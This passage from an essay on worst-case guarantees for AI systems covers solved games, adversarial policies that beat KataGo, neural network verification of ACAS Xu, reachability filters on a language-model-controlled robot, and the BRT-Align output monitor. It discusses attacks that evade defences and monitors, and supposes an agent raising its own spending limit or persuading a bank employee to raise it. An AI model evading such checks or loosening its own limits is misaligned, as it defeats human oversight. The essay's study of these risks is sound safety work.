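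The result is an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. This is stronger than a guarantee about average results because it holds in every game. The strategy may still miss a win after the opponent blunders, because the proof doesn't always show how to win from there.

Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Even he occasionally made losing oversights, and an opponent who knew where to find them could have won more often. If the computation behind the proof was correct, a player who follows the proof makes no such oversights. The researchers checked their results for consistency, and others independently verified parts of them.

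Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels of solution. In an *ultra-weakly solved* game, such as Hex on large boards, people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. A *weakly solved* game, such as checkers, also has a known strategy for achieving that result from the starting position. A *strongly solved* game has a known result for every position. An overseer needs at least a weak solution, because knowing that a safe strategy exists is little use without knowing the strategy.

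### Limit hold'em poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program cannot solve positions one at a time from the end of the game. The right bet depends on which other hands the opponent would have played in the same way. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) studied a two-player form of Texas hold'em in which the rules fix bet sizes and limit the number of raises. This game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

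The Cepheus strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 milli-big-blinds per hand. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. With a big blind of $10, a perfect opponent would gain about one cent per hand on average. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 milli-big-blinds per hand, alternately giving up half a big blind and a whole one.

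The researchers call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagine someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold for a one-sided test at 95% confidence is

1.64 × 5 / √(61 million) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand,

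or just over one milli-big-blind.

An algorithm called CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimization, computed the strategy. Two copies of the algorithm play each other repeatedly. For every action available at each decision point, a copy keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the copy was using. This total is the action's regret, and on the next pass the copy chooses actions in proportion to their regrets. CFR+ resets any negative total to zero, so an action that has looked bad for a long time returns as soon as it proves useful. The computation made 1,579 passes over the whole game in 68.5 days, on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each.

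The bound comes from a separate calculation of how much the best possible reply to the finished strategy would win. This calculation would have given the resulting strategy's true exploitability even if the training algorithm had contained an error.

Before 2011, nobody could do that calculation for full-sized poker programs, so researchers judged them by their results in competition. An extended version of the paper, published by Bowling and colleagues in 2017, shows that these results could mislead. The 2008 version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, lost to Cepheus by 22.5 milli-big-blinds a game. The 2009 version lost by slightly less, 18.9, but its exploitability was 441, compared with 267 for the 2008 version. Anyone choosing between them by these match results would have picked the program that a well-prepared opponent could beat by a much larger margin.

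### KataGo's worst opponent

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for a calculation like the one for poker. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores continuations. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes it stronger.

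Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo and let only its opponent learn. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position to anticipate the reply, but had no access to its weights. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

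The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this opponent took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 of its next games, so the problem would have seemed fixed by a conventional test.

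The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute that was used to train KataGo, and produced a second opponent that used a different method to win. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

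The second opponent is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. But its score against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's, so no single rating fits both sets of results.

A successful attack also gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose two players alternate colours under rules that exclude draws. With perfect play, the same colour always wins. Nobody has proved which colour that is, but each player would still score 1/2 on average because they alternate. If KataGo scores 2.7% against some opponent under these conditions, its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

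The weakness concerns large groups of stones that loop around and connect to themselves. KataGo misjudges whether such a group is in danger, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the group. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attack, reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested Go programs have trouble judging these groups, which are very rare in normal games. Self-play therefore gives a program little practice with them.

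People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would win practically every game against anyone.

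Recent events suggest that the gap between ordinary and hostile opponents remains. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). A month later Ke Jie, a winner of eight major titles, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs nine stones (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). A livestream is weaker evidence than a match, but his claim agrees with the earlier experiment.

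### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. Go should be a favourable case for such defences, because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and novices can easily learn to stop the attack.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022 they started a small share of self-play games from positions with looping groups, so that the program would learn to handle them. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.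 The researchers trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

Each defended program did well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against each one.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looping positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Looping positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
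| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% attacker found an entirely new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture, while all the others used variants of the loop. To a person the variants look alike and are about equally easy to stop, but a program trained on some of them still lost to the next one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer proposes that self-play leaves many separate flaws in how the program evaluates looping groups. A given attacker finds one or two of these flaws and stops searching, so training against it leaves the rest in place.

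The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536, and the one that won 81% against the arms-race program at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks in the arms race also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing power.

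They also propose measuring robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. This is a useful fallback when nobody can calculate exploitability. But an experiment only shows that an attack needs no more computing power than the researchers used. A better method could need less, and a person who has learned the attack needs none.

Later work hasn't removed the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the original attacker's success from 70% to 24%. But that attacker is a fixed opponent, and training KataGo on looping positions had already reduced its success to nearly zero without stopping new attackers. In 2026 KataGo moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights,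 but this is evidence about ordinary positions rather than those an attacker creates.

Other researchers are changing self-play to produce less exploitable strategies. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier et al., 2026) lowered exploitability in most of its benchmark games by keeping each new strategy close to a running average of earlier ones. *GARIP* (2026) tests a similar idea in small board games by freezing the finished program and training a new opponent against it. A low win rate for that opponent is some evidence that the program is hard to exploit, but an opponent with more training might do better. Only an exact best reply, like the one computed for Cepheus, gives an upper bound on how much any opponent could win.

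### Average-case and worst-case envelopes

Before 2022, the forecast that KataGo would beat every opponent seemed safe, but it was based on games against copies of itself, other strong programs and human experts, all trying to play well. The attackers played moves that no such opponent would choose, which led to positions that the earlier games gave almost no information about. More games of the same kind would have increased confidence in the forecast without making it more accurate.

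The record supported an *average-case envelope*. If D is the mix of opponents that a system meets, such an envelope has the form

average of u(a, b), with b drawn from D, ≥ c.

A *worst-case envelope* requires u(a, b) ≥ c for every b. The worst result is never better than the average and can be far worse.

An average-case envelope is appropriate when nobody is choosing cases to make the system fail, and it often allows better results than a worst-case envelope. For example, against a rock-paper-scissors player who usually throws rock, playing paper wins more often than playing at random. An average-case envelope requires some form of exchangeability, the assumption that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability. An attacker who studies the system before choosing a move breaks that assumption.

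Trusting a system because it is strong can make matters worse. 羊城晚报 notes that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are almost certain it has an answer ready. They are usually right in ordinary play, and the amateur watching Deep Blue reasons the same way. But a spectator who reasoned this way about KataGo's looping groups would have trusted the program until it lost them.

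Language agents meet both kinds of case, since most web pages and emails are not written with an agent in mind, but anyone can write one to mislead it. As *AutoDojo* (2026) points out, an attacker moves last and can adapt to whatever defence is in place, so success on a fixed set of attacks doesn't bound the worst case. Training against an attacker helps, as it did in Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model and an attacking model against each other, and the success rates of three automated attacks on one model fell from 45–62% to 7–25%. Those figures cover three known methods, and a new one could succeed more often.

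An exploitability calculation cannot replace such figures for most of the tasks people give to agents. The calculation needs a complete list of legal moves for both sides and a number for every outcome. Unlike poker, a task such as "research this supplier and write to them" has neither. The number of possible messages is another obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible messages just four tokens long, a fifth of the number of positions in checkers.

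The other people involved in a task are rarely pure opponents. A supplier and a customer, for example, can both gain from a deal. In such games, different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, so the game may have no single value to compute.

Even if an overseer could calculate a worst case, it would often be useless. The worst environment can always stop an agent from booking a flight, for instance by taking the airline's website offline, so the guaranteed success rate is zero however good the agent is. "Never pays more than £500" is a more promising target, because the software that controls payments can block any larger payment whatever a web page contains.

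## Reachability in aircraft collision avoidance

Payment software can enforce a limit because every payment passes through it. The laws of motion limit vehicles in a similar way. A car at motorway speed, for example, cannot stop within a metre. In reachability analysis, engineers use such limits to work out which states a vehicle can get into. The results hold for every driver, whatever they intend and even if they are far more skilled than the engineers.

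### Reachable sets and the safety value

A state is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can be in at a given later time, given its possible starting states, available actions and possible disturbances. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the next second it will travel between 16 and 21.5 metres. If the nearest obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car cannot hit it in that second, and an observer can be sure of this without predicting what the driver will do.

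The *backward reachable tube* contains all states from which the system will enter a failure state within a set time despite the best available control. For a car approaching a wall at speed v with maximum braking b, stopping takes v/b seconds. The car's average speed while braking is v/2, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If it is closer than that, it cannot avoid hitting the wall. With b = 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 metres at 20 m/s and 100 metres at 40 m/s. A driver who brakes as hard as possible from 20 m/s, starting 24 metres from the wall, hits it at 4 m/s.

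A *safety value function*, V(x), also measures how much room is left. Let h(x) be the margin to failure in state x, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for failure states. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in words is

V(x) = max over controls of min over time of h(x(τ)),

where x(τ) is the state at time τ. Each way of controlling the system has a smallest margin somewhere along its trajectory, and V is the largest of these smallest margins. It is therefore the best achievable worst-case margin. If V is zero or more, at least one way of controlling the system avoids failure. The states with V below zero make up the backward reachable tube. For a car d metres from the wall, full braking is the best control and the margin is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2b).

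The formula accounts for the car's braking but not the driver's intentions. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, V is 5 metres on a dry road. If rain halves the braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 50 metres and V falls to −20 metres. An overseer who relies on V therefore needs to know more about the road than about the driver. A positive V doesn't mean that the driver will brake. To guarantee safety, the car needs a backup controller that brakes in time if the driver doesn't.

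Real vehicles also face wind, ice and other disturbances. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) puts a state in the tube if, whatever the control, some allowed disturbance leads to failure. The calculation is then a zero-sum game between the control and the disturbance. It gives a worst-case envelope, like the bound on how much any opponent could win from the poker program Cepheus.

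### Grids and learned approximations

Few systems have a formula as simple as v²/(2b), so engineers usually compute V numerically. They lay a grid over the possible states, set V equal to h at the end of the time horizon, and then step backwards in time. At each step, the new V at a grid point is the smaller of h at that point and the best V the system can reach from there in one step. The checkers researchers worked backwards in the same way from positions they had already settled.

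The method is limited by the size of its grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the car and wall, with two variables, need 10,000 grid points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Two aircraft in level flight have eight variables, four for their positions and four for their velocities, so their grid would have 10¹⁶ points and take 40 petabytes to store at four bytes a point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, describes direct computation as intractable in most cases for this reason. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still cites the same exponential growth as the reason the classical method is confined to systems with few variables.

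A tool called DeepReach avoids the grid by training a neural network to approximate V. This makes larger systems manageable, but the network can be wrong and may assign a positive value to a state from which collision is unavoidable. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) therefore treats DeepReach's output as an approximation and adds assurances afterwards. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes how to use samples to recover a tube that is safe with a stated probability.

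For example, suppose an engineer draws 3,000 states at random from those the network rates as safe, simulates each one and sees no failures. The engineer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the states rated safe lead to failure. The learned approximation therefore gives an average-case envelope instead of a worst-case one. The failing states may all lie in one corner of the set, and an opponent who steers the vehicle there, or a controller that tends to go there, would meet them far more often than once in a thousand times.

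### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises its own aircraft, the *ownship*, to turn away from another aircraft, the *intruder*. As Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, the system's designers first used dynamic programming to compute a large table of advice. Researchers later proposed replacing the table with neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space.

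The proposal has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance between the aircraft;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed.

Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories: a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score and repeats the process every second. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs.

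In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program for proving properties of such networks, and tested it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each property specifies a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout that range. One property requires the network to command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the condition. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

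### Bounds through a small network

A network with two units is enough to show how a program can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has one input, x, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. y could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1, but the method can't rule this out because the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x.

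One remedy is to split the range. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

The other remedy is to bound each unit with a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on y, without any splitting.

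The leading tools use linear approximations to compute bounds quickly, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, every split doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units would produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so for large networks people usually settle for sound but incomplete tools, which can't prove some true properties.

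### The networks that verifiers can handle

ACAS Xu is now an easy test for verification tools. The 2026 competition checked four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Three of the 13 tools solved every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

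The table shows how the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, did on a selection of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
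| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's benchmarks, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The winner answered every question about VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 unanswered for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, partly because that benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions. A proof on any of the three image benchmarks also establishes much less than a proof of an ACAS Xu property. A typical question is whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label, and a proof covers only that picture and its close variants.

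Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner's only such error came on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so false proofs can also go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose any mistakes in ACT's answers, though they may all be right.

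Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck answered 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with no recorded errors, while the winner answered 3,164. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to supply a proof with each property they claim to have verified, which would remove the need to trust the verifier or whatever wrote it.

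Language models are also harder to verify than ACAS Xu, whose five inputs vary continuously, so one calculation can cover a range of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a language model must, in the worst case, try every possible text. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this search by first turning each sentence into 30 numbers. Its designers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and tried to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof does not cover the model that turned the sentences into numbers.

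Verifiers can already handle parts of a real language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes certified bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the mechanism that combines information from different words. The bounds do not cover the text GPT-2 generates.

### Why correct advisories can end in a collision

The properties proved for ACAS Xu don't establish that aircraft avoid each other. Each property concerns the output for a single set of inputs, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. Suppose a network alternated every second between commanding a hard left turn and a hard right turn. It would always meet the requirement to turn, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

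Bak and Tran therefore analysed the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next advisory. They assumed favourable conditions in which the intruder flies straight, each aircraft keeps a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately. They defined a failure as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

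Their method works backwards from collisions. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which made each network behave like a finite table. They divided the failure states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they computed which states could lead there one second later, ran the networks on those states, and discarded any for which the networks would have given different advice. They then repeated the process from the remaining states. If none remained, no flight could end in that piece. If they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had found a complete flight that ended in failure.

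The method only needs to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or type. The states it finds lead to a collision under the networks' advice, but a better controller might have escaped from some of them, so they are not the same as a backward reachable tube.

Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe and usually found a failure within a minute. They replayed the failures without the rounding and confirmed that they also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a gentle left turn to a hard right turn a few seconds before the collision. When the advice switched, the intruder was passing directly behind the ownship, and the angle giving its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak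 and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe, and they found a real failure at 964.1. The proof does not carry over to the original networks, because unrounded inputs can produce different advice.

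A proof of safety that assumes perfect sensing would not show that the system is safe with real sensors, but sensor error cannot explain a failure found under the same assumption. The failures therefore count against the networks, which are a compressed version of an early prototype. The result does not cover the original table or later versions of ACAS Xu.

Simulation alone would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in level flight and found an average of 17 failures a batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the aircraft at different altitudes and closing vertically, another 100 batches averaged 0.07 failures each, or about one in 21 million encounters. The fastest ownship in any of those failures flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search found. Random sampling fairly estimated how often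 the system fails in encounters drawn that way, but it was a poor guide to which encounters are dangerous.

Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions. A system can score well on that measure while causing some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the case of the intruder behind the ownship.

### A language model at the controls

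Language models are too large to verify with the methods used on ACAS Xu's networks, but an overseer can still bound what a model does with a vehicle. Hafez, Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* by placing a check between GPT-4o and a small wheeled robot.

GPT-4o received a text prompt giving the robot's position, direction, distance readings and distance to its goal. It replied with a plan for the next three steps, each consisting of a forward speed and a turning speed. When an obstacle was near, the check computed a forward reachable set for each step. If none of the sets touched the obstacle, the robot carried out the first step and GPT-4o planned again. Otherwise the check gradually adjusted the speeds to move the sets away from the obstacle. If the check couldn't find a safe plan in time, the robot fell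 back on its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop.

The researchers drove the robot in an empty space for 600 steps, recorded how it responded, and computed sets large enough to allow for noise and gaps in the data, all without writing down equations for the robot's motion.

Their proof of safety works step by step. The robot starts in a safe state and can stay there. At any later moment, it already has a safe plan that ends in a stop. It switches to a new plan only if the check confirms that the new plan is also safe and ends in a stop. Otherwise it continues with the old one, so it always has a safe plan. The proof holds whatever plan GPT-4o proposes, even one that would drive the robot into a wall.

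The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover a person who walks in front of the robot. It also assumes that the robot senses obstacles completely and immediately, and that it can stop within a known number of steps. The noise must stay within a known bound, and the recorded data must be good enough to bound how the robot behaves in situations that the recording did not include.

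Hafez and colleagues tested a simulated TurtleBot3 robot among blocks and in a furnished house, and a real JetRacer, a small car, in a laboratory. They report no collisions with either robot but do not say how many runs they made. The check took 0.04 seconds for a three-step plan with three obstacles and 0.22 seconds for a ten-step plan with five. A filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles, compared with 0.1 metres for their own method, and still allowed some collisions.

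The guarantee covers safety regardless of what the language model plans, but it does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal. How well the robot drove still depended on the model. The researchers had to set a minimum speed in the prompt because GPT-4o otherwise sometimes told the robot to stay still, and some wordings of the prompt led to plans that failed.

### Dynamics in a language agent's world

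The robot check relied on a measurable state, a limit on how far that state can change in one step, and a safe fallback. Some parts of an ordinary language agent's environment have all three. Suppose an agent manages an account holding £10,000, and the bank lets no more than £500 leave it per day. After a week the account holds at least £6,500, whatever the agent does. If the balance must never fall below £5,000 and the overseer reviews the account weekly, the overseer has to freeze it whenever the balance at a review is below £8,500, because up to £3,500 could leave before the next one.

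Quotas on storage, computing time and the number of emails sent also limit change per step. Read-only access is stricter, because the agent can't change the file in any number of steps. But unlike a car's braking power, these limits come from software and company policy, and an agent may be able to change them. If it can log in as the account's owner and raise the daily limit, or persuade a bank employee to raise it, then the limit is part of the state and the £6,500 bound no longer holds.

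Many other things an agent can affect have no useful limit on how much they can change in one step. A car approaching a wall must first cross the distance between them, which gives a monitor time to react, but a single command can delete a whole database. Backups can make the deletion recoverable, but nothing comparable exists for a disclosed password or a published accusation. A quota of ten emails a day limits how many people an agent can write to, but not what those people do in response.

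## Reachability applied to generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. A half-written reply may already be heading for an insult, much as a car can already be too close to a wall to stop. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply this idea in a method called BRT-Align, named after the backward reachable tube. It estimates whether unfinished text will become offensive, so that software can stop or redirect the model before that happens.

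### A value function for unfinished text

Reachability analysis requires a defined state. Partway through a reply, a language model's full state is a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, which grows with each token. Karnik and Bansal replace it with a fixed-length list of numbers, z_t, which is the model's internal representation, or *embedding*, of the latest token at its 20th layer. They also assume *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so that each state has exactly one successor.

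The paper defines failure using a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, which gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin to failure is ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c, and a margin of zero or less counts as failure.

The value V(z_t) is the smallest margin between the present token and the last one, T. The car's value function assumed the best available braking, but this one has no maximum over controls, because it predicts what the model will do if nobody intervenes. Working backwards from the end of the text, the recursion is

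- V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T);
- V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})) for t < T.

Suppose a four-token reply has margins of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. With γ = 1, the values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so the value is already negative at the first token because of the third token's margin.

Karnik and Bansal set γ to 0.99, a common technique that makes such recursions easier to learn but also reduces the effect of distant failures on V. If the margin is 0.4 at every token until a failure at −0.2, then V at k tokens before the failure is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.99^k. This is positive when k is more than 40, so even a perfectly learned V would give no alarm until about 40 tokens before the failure.

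Nobody can compute V for every embedding, so a small neural network learns it from replies that each model wrote to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful subjects. A simpler variant skips the recursion and learns to predict only the margin of the finished text. In the four-token example, its target would be 0.1 at every token, so it would miss the failure in the middle.

When V reaches zero, software can halt the reply or pass it to a person. It can also steer the model by changing the embedding. It does this only when V is at or below a threshold α, trying random changes up to a maximum size R and applying the one with the highest predicted V.

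### Detection and steering results

The experiments covered five open models, with 1.5 to about 20 billion parameters, and three prompt datasets. On Meta's Llama2-7b, the full method flagged 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. The simpler variant flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods based on control theory were useless as monitors for this model, since one flagged almost every completion and the other flagged almost none.

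A monitor with these error rates would still raise many false alarms. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. In 1,000 such replies, the full method would flag about 139 offensive and 215 inoffensive ones, so three in five alarms would be false. About half of the simpler variant's alarms would be false.

Some of these alarms may be less mistaken than they look, because the tests judged each completion only by its final score, while the recursion also responds to text that crosses the threshold partway through. The tests would have counted an alarm on the four-token example as false.

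Karnik and Bansal report that the full method warns of harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. But the averages in their table measure how far into the reply the first flagged token appears (between 7 and 12 tokens), not how far it comes before the offensive words.

Steering made 54% of Falcon-7B's offensive replies inoffensive and 85% of Qwen2-1.5B's, with the other three models in between. Across all prompts, the share of inoffensive replies from Llama2-7b rose from 90.1% to 95.9%. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering reportedly repaired 67% of offensive replies. If it had left the other replies unchanged, the inoffensive share should have risen from 98.1% to about 99.4%, but it rose only to 98.3%. The two results come from different averages, which may explain part of the gap, but steering may also have made some harmless replies offensive. Every false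 alarm from the monitor triggers steering, so there were many chances for this to happen.

The changes to the embedding were not always small. For Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers allowed changes of up to 100 in size, although the longest embedding they found in that model had a length of 80. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, warn that strong steering can push a model's internal states away from any that occur naturally and degrade the text. One steered reply from Llama2-7b was inoffensive, as intended, but invited the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

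### The word "guaranteed"

Karnik and Bansal write that a model is "guaranteed" to produce a harmful completion if the smallest future margin is zero or less, and that harm is "inevitable" once V reaches zero. This holds by definition for the true margin if "harmful" means whatever the classifier rejects. But the monitor uses a learned estimate of that margin, so a flag does not guarantee harm. The monitor flagged a quarter of Llama2-7b's inoffensive completions.

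Relying on greedy decoding is another weakness, because many deployed systems sample tokens at random. Suppose a model gives a polite word a probability of 51% and an insult 49%. Greedy decoding always produces the polite word, so V can be positive, but about half of the sampled replies would contain the insult.

The embedding also leaves out information. The next token depends on the whole cache, so two conversations can have nearly the same embedding for the latest token and then continue differently. No function of that embedding can give the correct answer for both. In the car example, by contrast, position and speed, together with the braking, determined whether the car would stop in time.

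Finally, the classifier measures offensiveness, which is only one kind of harm. One of the datasets, UltraSafety, contains 3,000 harmful instructions written to get around a model's safety training. The classifier rated between 96% and 99.6% of the five models' unsteered replies to them as safe. Some of these replies were presumably refusals or nonsense, but politely worded instructions for making a weapon could also be rated safe. The researchers acknowledge that their tests leave out harms such as misinformation. BRT-Align is best understood as an early-warning classifier with measured error rates, and its results give an average-case envelope for one kind of bad text.

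### What prompts can reach

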